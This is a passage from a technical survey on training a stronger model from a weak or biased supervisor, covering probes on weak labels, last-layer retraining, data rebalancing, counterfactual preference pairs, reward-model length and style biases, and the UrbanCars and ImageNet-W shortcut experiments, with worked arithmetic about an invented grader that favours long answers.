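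Unlike in the 78% result, the researchers had not fine-tuned the student first and the probes' labels were weak, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters more. It also doesn't show that probes on weak labels always fail. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label ImageNet photographs for two stronger models that had been pretrained without labels. Linear probes on the stronger models' frozen features reached 60.7% accuracy (a PGR of about 0.58) and 64.2% (about 0.42).

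Filtering can go wrong with the grader who likes long answers. Suppose the four kinds of answer are equally common and a probe has learned the grader's approval rates exactly. The filter first drops the labels the probe disagrees with most, which are rejections of correct long answers and approvals of wrong short ones. These labels are all wrong, so dropping them helps, but they make up only 2.5% of the data. The filter then starts dropping approvals of correct short answers and rejections of wrong long ones, where the grader was right. Once it has dropped 10% of the data, the remaining labels are 66.7% accurate, down from 67.5% before filtering. Relabelling every answer with the label the probe rates more likely lowers accuracy to 50%. Nobody identified the supervisor's distractors in EleutherAI's datasets, so it is unknown whether anything like this happened there.

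Liu and colleagues had more success by retraining the fine-tuned student on the examples where it was most confident. They report consistent and substantial improvements, and the method needs no group labels. It might work better because they selected examples with a fine-tuned student rather than a probe on a pretrained one. But with a grader like the one above, a student that had learned the approval rates would be most confident on correct long answers and wrong short ones, so length would be confounded with correctness in the retraining data.

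### Random errors in the small set

In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) tested last-layer retraining with wrong labels. They took networks trained on clean labels and flipped a random share of the labels in the retraining set. The first row below shows results for balancing by group, as in DFR, with correct information about the backgrounds. SELF and RAD retrain without group labels.

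| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | No flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing by known groups | 92.3% | 89.5% | 78.1% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 19.5% |
| RAD after correcting labels by neighbours | 90.9% | 90.7% | 86.9% |

SELF and RAD look for rare examples among those that a biased model gets wrong. A common example with a flipped label also counts as an error, so both methods retrain on mislabelled examples. SELF is affected most because it keeps only the examples with the highest loss. The remedy in the last row is to give each example the majority label of its nearest neighbours in the network's features before searching for rare examples.

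Stromberg and colleagues designed this remedy for random errors, which correctly labelled neighbours can outvote. The grader's errors depend on length, so the result depends on which answers are neighbours. If answers cluster by correctness alone, the grader has approved 67.5% of a correct answer's neighbours, and the vote fixes every label. If they cluster by both correctness and length, a correct short answer's neighbours are other correct short answers. The grader has rejected 60% of these, so the vote would reject every correct short answer. Neighbour voting therefore helps with a biased grader only if correctness already stands out more than length in the student's features. The networks in these experiments were trained on clean labels, so they are more likely to have such features than a student trained on the grader's labels.

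### How many trusted labels

The roughly 500 balanced examples for Waterbirds include about 125 from each group. Finding them can take far more work than labelling them. The rarest group makes up 56 of the 4,795 training images, and at that rate an engineer would have to check about 10,700 random images to find 125 from that group. Searching by the distractor reduces the work. For example, someone who needs correct short answers can start by looking only at short answers.

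*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* introduced SELF, a method that needs fewer labels to choose the retraining examples. One version retrains on examples where the trained model and a copy from earlier in training disagree. It came close to DFR with no group labels and with class labels for under 3% of the held-out data. Those class labels have to be correct, but experts could plausibly check so few.

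An engineer who has a few hundred trusted labels should also check how much the weak labels add. Fitting a last layer to ImageNet features on balanced data, with no training on the confounded set, gave 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. Training on the confounded set as well added about 4 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA. In the language experiment, fine-tuning on weak labels added 6 points to a probe trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues compared training strategies in that experiment but did not vary the number of true labels, so it is still unknown how few would be enough for a language model.

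EleutherAI draws a related conclusion from its negative results. The methods it tested worked on some datasets but not others, so anyone relying on weak-to-strong generalization needs some more reliable labels even to check that it happened. If such labels are available only for easier questions, what a model learns from those questions has to carry over to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning whole models on correctly labelled easy examples. In preliminary tests on language tasks, training on the easiest 30% of examples carried over well to harder ones. In chess, models trained only on easy puzzles did no better on the hardest puzzles than models with no puzzle training.

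## Rebalancing data that carry weak labels

DFR balances a few hundred trusted examples and does not change the large training set. An engineer with no trusted examples can instead rebalance the large set until length no longer predicts the grader's label, then train the whole student on it. This works with any training method and requires no access to the student's activations. But the engineer must balance the data using the grader's labels, some of which are wrong.

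### Subsampling, reweighting and counterfactual pairs

Subsampling discards examples of the common combinations of label and distractor until every combination is equally frequent. Reweighting keeps all the examples and multiplies each one's loss by

w = P(label) × P(distractor) / P(label and distractor)

Each example's weight is how often its combination of label and distractor would occur if the two were unrelated, divided by how often it does occur, so rare combinations count for more.

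Subsampling wastes data. Reweighting can fail on a large network because the network may fit every training label, and multiplying a near-zero loss by ten changes little. Reweighting works better with early stopping or strong regularization.

Both methods need the distractor's value for every example, which is easy to compute for many stylistic features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several of them by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

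Another approach is to add counterfactual pairs. Someone rewrites an answer to change only the distractor, and the engineer labels the two versions so that the distractor earns no credit. Unlike weighting, this can supply combinations missing from the data, such as code containing English when all the existing code contains Spanish. The rewrite must keep a correct answer correct, and the engineer has to set the new label by rule rather than ask the grader. If the distractor is length, for example, the grader would approve the longer version more often.

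All three methods are meant to make the distractor unrelated to the intended concept when labels are correct, but with weak labels, subsampling and reweighting can only make it unrelated to the label.

### Balancing the grader's approvals

In the original grading example, correctness and length are already unrelated, so balancing the data on them has no effect. Approval and length are strongly related, because the grader approves 77.5% of long answers and 22.5% of short ones.

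In a set of 10,000 answers, with 2,500 of each kind, the rarest combinations of label and length contain 1,125 answers each, so the engineer keeps 1,125 from every combination. The engineer picks these at random, so the mix of correct and wrong answers within each combination stays the same.

| Label and length | Before | Kept | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, long | 3,875 | 1,125 | 690 | 435 |
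| Rejected, long | 1,125 | 1,125 | 125 | 1,000 |
| Approved, short | 1,125 | 1,125 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Rejected, short | 3,875 | 1,125 | 435 | 690 |

The right labels are the approvals of correct answers and the rejections of wrong ones. There are now 690 + 1,000 + 1,000 + 690 = 3,380 of them among 4,500 answers, so label accuracy has risen from 67.5% to 75.1%. The likelier label has also changed for two kinds of answer:

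| Kind of answer | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 95% | 85% (690 of 815) |
| Correct, short | 40% | 70% (1,000 of 1,435) |
| Wrong, long | 60% | 30% (435 of 1,435) |
| Wrong, short | 5% | 15% (125 of 815) |

A student that predicts the likelier label now gets every answer right. Its PGR is 1, compared with −0.54 before.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. After balancing, the labels at each length are half approvals and half rejections. If the grader approves correct answers more often than wrong answers of the same length, then at that length more than half of the correct answers and fewer than half of the wrong ones have approvals. The same holds when 85% of correct answers are short and 85% of wrong ones are long. In that case, a student that cannot see length learns the rule backwards. In the balanced data, the grader approves 56% of the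 correct short answers and 44% of the wrong long ones.

Balancing also solves a problem with inoculation adapters. On hard questions, the engineer needs many answers of known correctness to set an adapter's length preference *k* precisely enough. Balancing has the same effect as an adapter with a *k* of about 1.2, which the engineer gets from the approval rates alone. On the hard questions, balancing would adjust automatically. But the signal would be faint, because the grader would approve about 52.5% of correct answers and 47.5% of wrong ones, and any other habit of the grader could easily outweigh that difference.

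Balancing also creates a correlation between length and correctness. Before balancing, half of the answers of each length were correct. Afterward, 815 of the 2,250 long answers (36.2%) and 1,435 of the 2,250 short ones (63.8%) are correct. This is because most of the discarded answers were approved long ones, which tend to be correct, or rejected short ones, which tend to be wrong.

Because of this, length keeps some influence on the labels. The grader's average label changes from 0.35*c* + 0.55*l* to about

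0.54*c* + 0.15*l*

Long answers are now correct less often, so the grader can approve them as often as short ones only if it still favours them at equal correctness. A student that learns this rule ranks correct answers above wrong ones but still prefers the longer of two equally correct answers. The remaining preference for length is 0.28 relative to correctness, the same as TC-LEACE leaves when an engineer fits it with the grader's approvals.

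### Copying each label to a rewritten answer

Counterfactual pairs can remove that preference. Suppose the engineer writes a version of every answer at the other length and copies the grader's label to it. Half the correct short answers in the enlarged set are originals, which the grader approved 40% of the time, and half are shortened long answers, which carry a 95% approval rate. The overall approval rate is 67.5% for correct answers of either length and 32.5% for wrong answers of either length. The average label is 0.35*c*, with no length term, so the student is right every time even though label accuracy is still 67.5%.

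But copying labels has the same effect as hiding length from the student, so it also teaches the reverse of the rule when most correct answers are short and most wrong ones are long. Balancing the data before copying the labels avoids this and gives 60% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones, whatever their length. These figures are only arithmetic about an invented grader, and they assume that rewriting an answer never changes whether it is correct.

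### Two kinds of imbalance

The closest direct study is *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, in which Liu, Dong and Lei consider group imbalance in two datasets. The supervisor learns from a labelled set in which a share η_ℓ of the examples belong to a minority group, such as landbirds photographed over water. It then labels the student's training pool, where the minority share is η_u. At a share of 50%, the background gives no information about the type of bird.

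Their theory concerns a regression task. A core feature determines the true answer, and a group feature marks whether an example is typical or unusual. The supervisor and student can both represent the true answer exactly, but the supervisor mixes the two kinds of feature together in more dimensions. It trains on a limited number of labels that are correct apart from random noise. With large amounts of data, and apart from a common factor for the noise and the size of the labelled set, the expected errors on a test set with minority share η_t are

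supervisor: p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² |μ_T|² / σ²

student: p_TS + |(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S|² / σ²

The symbols have these meanings:

- p_T is the number of dimensions the supervisor uses for group information, plus one.
- μ_T and μ_S are the distances and directions between the two groups in the supervisor's and the student's representations, and σ² is the spread within a group.
- Ξ measures how much the two models' ways of representing the groups overlap, and p_TS is 1 plus the total squared overlap.

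The student's formula also has a small term that vanishes as the pool grows.

In both formulas, the first part is the error from fitting noise. This error is no larger for the student than for the supervisor, because the student cannot represent all of the supervisor's noise. The second part of the supervisor's error comes from the difference between the mix of groups in its training set and the mix in the test. The student's error also depends on any mismatch between the pool and the supervisor's training set.

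This happens because the supervisor, like a fitted regression line, is most reliable near the average of its training data. If the two models represent groups in completely different ways, the student cannot follow how the supervisor's errors vary with the group, so it learns their average over the pool. The supervisor is most reliable at that average when the pool has the same mix of groups as its training set, and less reliable when the mix differs.

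For example, suppose there is no overlap, p_T is 2 and |μ_T|²/σ² is 20. The supervisor was trained on data with 5% minority examples, and the test set is balanced. The supervisor's error is 2 + 0.45² × 20 = 6.05. A student whose pool also has 5% minority examples has an error of 1. If the engineer balances the pool, the student's error rises to 1 + 0.45² × 20 = 5.05, so it loses most of its advantage over the supervisor.

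The student can do worse than its supervisor. If their representations don't overlap, the supervisor share is 40% and the pool share is 10%, this happens on a balanced test once |μ_T|²/σ² exceeds 12.5(p_T − 1), no matter how large the pool is. If the two shares are equal and the pool is large enough, the student never does worse, and it gains more when the representations overlap less.

The best pool share does not always match the supervisor share. In simulations with a supervisor share of 10%, the best pool share rose from 10% to 34% as the groups moved further apart in the student's representation. If the supervisor's data are balanced, a balanced pool is always best.

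The theory doesn't address the grader's bias toward long answers, which would persist however many answers the grader had seen. The supervisor in the theory makes errors that come from noise and have no consistent direction. With unlimited data, it would learn the true answer exactly, even from an imbalanced set.

### Balancing only the student's pool

The experiments resemble the grader's situation more closely, since an image classifier trained on imbalanced photographs can learn to rely on the background. Liu and colleagues used five pretrained image models, including ResNet-18, CLIP and DINOv2, which gave ten pairs of supervisor and student. They froze the models and trained only a final linear classifier, so the results don't cover full fine-tuning. They trained the supervisors on correct labels and the students on the supervisors' labels, and used balanced test sets.

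When the supervisor's training set was balanced, raising the minority share in the pool increased the student's gain over the supervisor in average accuracy for all ten pairs on Waterbirds and BFFHQ, nine on BG-COCO and seven on ImageNet-9. The weak labels here have no strong bias towards the distractor, so the main problem is confounded data, which balancing is designed to fix.

When the supervisor had trained on the original imbalanced data, balancing the pool usually reduced the gain:

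| Dataset | Task | Distractor | Original minority share | Gain fell, average accuracy | Gain fell, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 5% | 7 of 10 pairs | 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | young or old face | gender | 0.5% | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | cat or dog | indoors or outdoors | 5% | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | nine kinds of object | background | 0% | 9 of 10 | not defined |

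On average across pairs, students beat their supervisors on all four datasets when the pool was as imbalanced as the supervisor's training set. The advantage shrank as the pool became more balanced.

In these experiments, a smaller gain means a worse student rather than a better supervisor. The appendix reports changes in the gain, not the students' accuracies, but Liu and colleagues state there that they kept the labelled data unchanged while they varied the pool. The supervisor's score was therefore constant, so each point lost from the gain is a point lost from the student's accuracy.

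They also plot worst-group accuracy itself for one pair of models on three datasets. On BFFHQ, it stayed at roughly 60% or below with a biased supervisor and a balanced pool, and at roughly 80% or above with a balanced supervisor and an imbalanced pool. So the supervisor's bias did much more harm on BFFHQ than the pool's imbalance.

Balancing may also hurt for a simpler reason than the one in the theory. A biased supervisor makes most of its mistakes on unusual examples, so raising their share of the pool from 5% to 50% gives the student far more wrong labels, and these errors correlate with the background.

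Liu and colleagues used the true type of bird to balance birds against backgrounds. An engineer with only weak labels would instead balance the supervisor's labels against backgrounds, so these results are not evidence against balancing the grader's approvals.

Suppose that 5% of the images on each background are unusual, and that the supervisor labels 95% of typical images correctly but only 40% of unusual ones. It would then label most landbirds over water as waterbirds. If the engineer reweights the images so that both labels are equally common on each background, label accuracy falls from 92% to 63%, because most images with the rarer label are mislabeled. But the correct label becomes the more common one in every group. Landbirds over water now have the correct label 90% of the time, and waterbirds over water 58% of the time. Label accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between balancing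 schemes. This could be tested with the same models and datasets by changing only the weights.

### Retraining on confident examples

The remedy from Liu and colleagues retrains the fine-tuned student on the same weak labels, using only the part of the pool where it is most confident. They also replace the usual cross-entropy loss with generalized cross-entropy, which tolerates wrong labels better:

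loss = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger values, each example's gradient is *p*^*q* times its gradient under cross-entropy. If *q* is 0.7 and the student gives the weak label a probability of 1%, the gradient is only about 4% as large. Weak labels that the student considers very unlikely therefore have little effect on its training.

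Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair and setting. The three failures all had a biased supervisor and a balanced pool. The improvements below are relative to the student's accuracy before the remedy, so they are not percentage points:

| Relative improvement | Biased supervisor, balanced pool: average | Worst group | Balanced supervisor, imbalanced pool: average | Worst group |
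|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.7% | 32.2% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| BFFHQ | 3.1% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| BG-COCO | 4.5% | 3.7% | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.2% | not defined | 12.2% | not defined |

On Waterbirds, the remedy also did better than the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues in both settings.

With a biased supervisor, selecting the examples mattered more than changing the loss. Using the whole pool instead of only the confident part lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8.6 percentage points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4. BFFHQ and BG-COCO showed the same pattern.

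With a biased supervisor and a balanced pool, nearly all the confident examples came from the majority group, so selecting them undoes the balancing. The supervisor had labelled nearly all of these examples correctly.

This rebalancing in effect replaces systematic label errors with confounded labels, as it would with the grader who likes long answers. The student will then follow whichever feature is more salient to it. Pretrained image models seem to have good features for birds and other objects. But lying was among the weakest features in the language-model experiments, so the same remedy could leave a language model following length.

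The method also requires choosing the share of examples to keep and the value of *q*. Liu and colleagues searched over both. Where they needed a validation set, they took it from the balanced test data, which have true labels. An engineer training on weak labels would have to choose these settings without such data, or collect some.

### Length and style in reward models

Experiments on reward models use real human labels, which depend partly on length and style. Some of those labels are presumably wrong, but nobody knows which, so these experiments cannot separate confounded labels from systematic errors as cleanly as the grading example does.

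*One Bias After Another* reports rank correlations between reward and length of 0.37 and 0.27 for two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. A correlation alone does not establish a bias, since longer replies may be better. The correlation is also hard to correct. When the researchers applied a length correction to data unlike the data they had fitted it on, the 0.37 correlation rose to 0.44 and the other did not change significantly.

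A correction can also work on average but fail in particular cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested a published method that adjusts rewards after training so that they no longer depend on length. Across all prompts in one benchmark, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among replies to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On a set of maths problems, all five models still favoured longer replies, and the four strongest did so more than before the correction. Using the adjusted rewards to pick the best of several solutions lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one model. Balancing the grader's approvals has a milder form of the same problem, because it removes the link with length overall but not among equally correct answers.

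Matched pairs avoid this by comparing two versions of one reply. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a language model to rewrite replies to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Rewriting can itself change a reply's quality, so the paper compared each altered reply with a second rewrite that removed the added feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, reward models disagreed with the majority of judges on 39.4% of pairs.

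The models could have learned to prefer such features from their training data. When only one of two replies used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. In the matched pairs, reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. People often liked the lists too, so a preference for structure is not clearly an error.

### Training on counterfactual preferences

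The same researchers then used rewriting to correct the models. They took training pairs in which neither reply had the feature, added it to the rejected reply, and trained the model to prefer the original chosen reply over the altered one. They mixed in ordinary preference data to keep the training set from becoming too unusual.

When the labels come from a biased grader, it is useful to reuse only those for pairs without the spurious feature. For example, if neither reply in a pair is long, a preference for length cannot have decided between them. The grader's other biases may still have affected these labels.

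Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall scores on the RewardBench benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection. The original models favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy less than people did. In the new training pairs, the reply with the feature is always the rejected one, so the models learn to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. With only 100 pairs per feature, some of these smaller changes could also be noise.

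*RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a check on the labels. It also inserts a known bias into the rejected reply, and then a judge that isn't told which reply was chosen compares the two for quality. The pair stays in the training set only if the judge finds the chosen reply better in substance and the bias present only in the rejected one. This would catch some of the grader's mistakes as well as bad rewrites. However, it requires a judge that can recognise the better reply, and such a judge may not exist for the questions on which people want to use weak-to-strong training.

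A second kind of pair changes only the spurious features of a reply, so that the model learns to ignore them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines these pairs with others that change the reply's real quality, so that the model learns to respond to it. The resulting reward models beat the baselines on RewardBench and on a benchmark designed to expose spurious correlations.

Counterfactual replies can also guide reweighting. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to alter the formatting, wording or tone of the chosen reply, then measures how much the model's preference for it changes. The more the preference changes, or the more often it reverses, the less weight the original pair gets, down to a minimum of 0.1. The altered replies are not used as training examples.

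They trained two Qwen3 reward models on human preferences and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard section uses comparisons where style is a poor guide to quality. Accuracy on that section rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy section stayed about the same.

Accuracy on the hard section depended on when Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the weights. Calculating them once, before training, reduced accuracy to 38.5%, lower than without reweighting. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and updating them throughout training gave the full 50.0%. Before a model has learned to judge replies, it gives little indication of which pairs will later lead it to learn a shortcut.

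Fixed weights can work when they come from the labels instead of the model. The grader's approval rates for long and short answers stay the same throughout training, so an engineer can calculate the weights in advance. These weights correct for the grader's preference for length but do not adjust to what the student has learned. If length is much more salient to the student than correctness, the student may still learn the small preference for length that remains in the balanced labels before it learns to recognise correct answers.

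## Whether removing known distractors protects against others

Erasing, blocking and rebalancing all require someone to identify the distractor first. The grader who likes long answers may also have biases that nobody has noticed, such as trusting a confident tone, and the student can learn those too. Suppressing the length feature could make the student more or less likely to learn them.

Removing one distractor may weaken others if they overlap. For example, long answers may also tend to sound confident, or the student may represent length and confidence in similar directions. Even if the distractors are unrelated, each removal leaves fewer features that the student could learn instead of correctness. However, the student is still trained to fit the weak labels, so once length is removed it may rely on the next strongest distractor.

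### A grader with two bad habits

Let *y* be correctness, *s* length and *t* a confident tone, each +1 or −1 and all unrelated to one another. The grader approves an answer with probability

0.5 + 0.12*y* + 0.20*s* + 0.16*t*

These approvals match correctness 62% of the time, tone 66% and length 70%.

A student that predicts the likelier label in effect takes a weighted vote of correctness, length and tone. When length and tone agree, their combined weight of 0.36 exceeds correctness's 0.12, so the student follows them and is right half the time. They disagree on half of the answers, where they nearly cancel, leaving a weight of only 0.04. The student then follows correctness and is always right, which brings its overall accuracy to 75%. If the engineer erases only length, the student follows tone whenever tone conflicts with correctness, and accuracy falls to 50%. Erasing tone as well raises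 accuracy to 100%.

| Removed | Right about correctness | PGR | Ranks a correct answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 0.34 | 69% |
| Length | 50% | −0.32 | 75% |
| Tone | 50% | −0.32 | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Removing either distractor alone lowers accuracy by 25 points, because each had been counteracting the other. An engineer who tests one removal at a time may therefore decide to keep both.

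By contrast, the AUROC of the student's predicted approval rates (last column) improves with every removal. Removing length alone would therefore help a reward model, which only has to rank answers, but hurt a classifier that has to accept or reject each answer.

Partial removal lowers accuracy here only if the remaining distractor outweighs correctness and the coefficients on the two distractors differ by less than the coefficient on correctness. If tone had a coefficient of 0.10, removing length would be enough. If length outweighed correctness and tone together, the student would follow length from the start and be right only half the time, so removing length could not lower accuracy further. The example also assumes that the features are unrelated and that the student learns the approval rates accurately.

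### When the habits overlap

Now suppose length and tone are still unrelated to correctness but have a correlation of 0.6, so they agree on 80% of answers. Before either distractor is removed, the student is right 60% of the time, because the two cancel each other less often.

LEACE removes length and the part of tone that covaries with it, leaving *y* and *t* − 0.6*s*. With approvals scored as +1 and rejections as −1, a linear student gives these two features weights of 0.24 and 0.32. Where length and tone agree, the second feature is only ±0.4, so it contributes about 0.13, less than correctness does, and the student follows correctness. Where they disagree, it is ±1.6 and the student follows tone. Accuracy rises to 90%, although nobody identified tone as a problem. This works only if the correlation between length and tone exceeds 0.25; below that, the student still follows tone on every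 answer.

Hiding length without changing the tone feature has the opposite effect. The model then uses tone as a proxy for length, so tone's weight rises to 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.56 and accuracy falls to 50%. Overlap between distractors helps only if the method also removes the information they share.

### The Whac-A-Mole study

The best-known experiment on this question is in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), by Li, Evtimov and colleagues. They built an image dataset called UrbanCars, where a model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car on a background, with another object beside it. In the training set, 95% of city cars have a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear at the same rates with country backgrounds and objects, such as forest roads and cows.

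The two distractors are independent once the type of car is known. Both match the car in 90.25% of training images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The data are confounded, but every label is correct.

Worst-group accuracy is a poor measure here, because it mostly reflects the images where both distractors mislead. The researchers instead started from accuracy on the training mix of images and measured how far it fell in three cases: with an unusual background, with an unusual object, and with both. They trained ResNet-50 networks using four classes of method:

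- General methods use no information about distractors. Mixup blends pairs of images, for example, and spectral decoupling (SD) penalizes large outputs.
- Targeted augmentation changes a known distractor in the training images.
- Some methods use labels for the distractor, as DFR and group DRO do.
- Others guess those labels from the behaviour of a biased model.

The first table leaves out the methods that use distractor labels. Gaps are in percentage points.

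| Method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Mixup | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Cutout | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
| AugMix | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| SD | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 |
| CF+F (targeted) | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| LfF (guesses labels) | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| JTT, after 1 epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
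| JTT, after 2 epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, after 1 epoch | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, after 2 epochs | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| DebiAN (guesses labels) | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Excluding the researchers' own method in the last row, nine of the twelve treatments narrowed one gap and widened the other. Mixup, SD and DebiAN narrowed both, though DebiAN barely did. Some of the failures were minor. For example, CF+F widened the background gap by 0.7 points but narrowed the gap for images in which both distractors were unusual by about 50.

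The results for JTT and EIIL show a model's reliance shifting from one distractor to another during training. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the ordinary model's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two, both figures were about 71%. JTT and EIIL use an early model to guess which images contain a misleading distractor. A model from the first epoch mainly picks out images with misleading backgrounds, and correcting for those widens the object gap. Using a model from the second epoch has the reverse effect.

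### Labels for only one distractor

Li and colleagues also tested four methods with correct labels for either both distractors or just one. Each cell below shows the background gap, then the object gap.

| Method | Labels for both | Background only | Object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | −10.9, −3.6 | −4.2, −26.9 | −31.4, −0.5 |
| Domain-independent training | −2.2, −1.0 | +2.2, −27.0 | −36.1, +2.8 |
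| Subsampling | −4.7, −0.3 | +1.3, −36.4 | −60.2, +2.5 |
| DFR | −10.7, −6.9 | −9.8, −13.6 | −19.1, −8.6 |

Every method narrowed both gaps when given labels for both shortcuts. With labels for only one, the gap for the other grew in all eight cases, to between 1.2 and 3.9 times its size under ordinary training. Li and colleagues conclude that mitigating one shortcut increases reliance on the others.

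However, a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the object. The object gap is measured only on images with a usual background, which helps an ordinary model but not one that ignores backgrounds. An unusual object will therefore mislead the second model more often, even if both models give the object the same weight. Similarly, in the three-feature example, when only tone is misleading, correctness and length together outweigh it, but correctness alone does not once length is removed.

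A fairer comparison, which can be calculated from the published figures, averages the effect of the object over usual and unusual backgrounds. Under ordinary training, changing the object from usual to unusual lowers accuracy by about 33 points. After treatment for background alone, the drop is 40 points with group DRO, 38 with subsampling, 32 with DFR and 28 with domain-independent training. Changing the background in the same way lowers accuracy by about 37 points under ordinary training. After treatment for the object alone, the drop is 44 points with group DRO, 64 with subsampling, 39 with DFR and 38 with domain-independent training.

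By this measure, group DRO and subsampling made models rely more on the untreated distractor. The other two methods made little difference, and in one case reliance seems to have fallen by about five points. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance because it cannot rise much once it is close to 100%, but these figures support a milder conclusion than the one in the study's title.

Overall performance was also better than the gaps suggest. If all four combinations of background and object are equally common, ordinary training scores about 74%. Seven of the eight partly treated models score between 74% and 83%, and the eighth, subsampled by object, scores 64%. Domain-independent training with labels for both distractors reaches 88%.

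Treating both distractors at once can mean discarding most of the training data. Subsampling cuts every combination of car, background and object to the size of the rarest ones, which have only ten images each. It therefore keeps 80 of the 8,000 training images, and its accuracy on the usual mix of images falls to 71.1%. If there were a third distractor with the same 95% correlation, only one training image would be expected to have all three mismatched with the car.

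### The same cars with weak labels

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a weak supervisor, but an ordinary UrbanCars model would be suitable. It correctly classifies about 99% of images where both distractors match the car, 82% to 86% of those where only one does, and 28% of those where neither does. If it labelled new images for a student, it would mislabel most of those where neither distractor matches, because it relies on the distractors.

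On a pool with equal numbers of each combination, a student that learned the likelier label for every combination would be right 75% of the time, as in the three-feature example. But removing the background alone should be enough. If the student cannot see backgrounds, the labels on images with an unusual object are right about 57% of the time, the average of 86% and 28%. That is more than half, so the likelier label is right for every image. Removing only the object also works, and the corresponding figure is about 55%.

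This differs from the grader because the supervisor relies on the car more than on either distractor alone. The prediction assumes the student follows the likelier label exactly and the supervisor treats both types of car alike. An experimenter could check it by labelling new images with the model and removing one distractor at a time.

### Watermarks on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found a distractor in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, possibly because they come from the websites of box factories. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has this watermark.

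ImageNet-W adds a similar watermark to every validation image to test whether models use it. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models tested was 10.7 points. Accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points, because models recognised more of them by the watermark. Even CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images and applied to ImageNet without further training, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons.

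This gave ImageNet three known distractors: watermark, texture and background. The researchers kept ResNet-50's features fixed and retrained the last layer on images altered to break one or more of these distractors. The carton column shows how much adding the watermark raises accuracy on cartons, so a smaller number is better.

| Distractor altered | Watermark gap | Carton gain | Texture gap | Background gap |
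|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermark | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Texture | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Altering texture or background increased the carton gain. A plausible reason is that repainting an image in another style preserves the shape of a watermark's characters and sometimes makes them stand out more, and replacing the background leaves a watermark on the box in place. However, the validation set has only 50 cartons, so the increase from 30 to 36 points amounts to three photographs.

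Background augmentation also helped slightly with texture, which it was not designed to change. It narrowed the texture gap by 1.0 point, and by 1.7 points on a second texture test. In the same run, one measure of reliance on the watermark improved slightly and the other got worse.

More pretraining did not consistently reduce the problem. With a linear probe, SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 19.8 points on drawings and other renditions of objects, compared with 50.4 for a model of the same architecture trained on ImageNet. But SWAG's background gap was larger, at 10.4 points against 5.4. When SWAG was fine-tuned instead, its background gap was 4.4 points. This agrees with the feature-strength results, in which the training method changed which features a model relied on.

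### Training against several distractors at once

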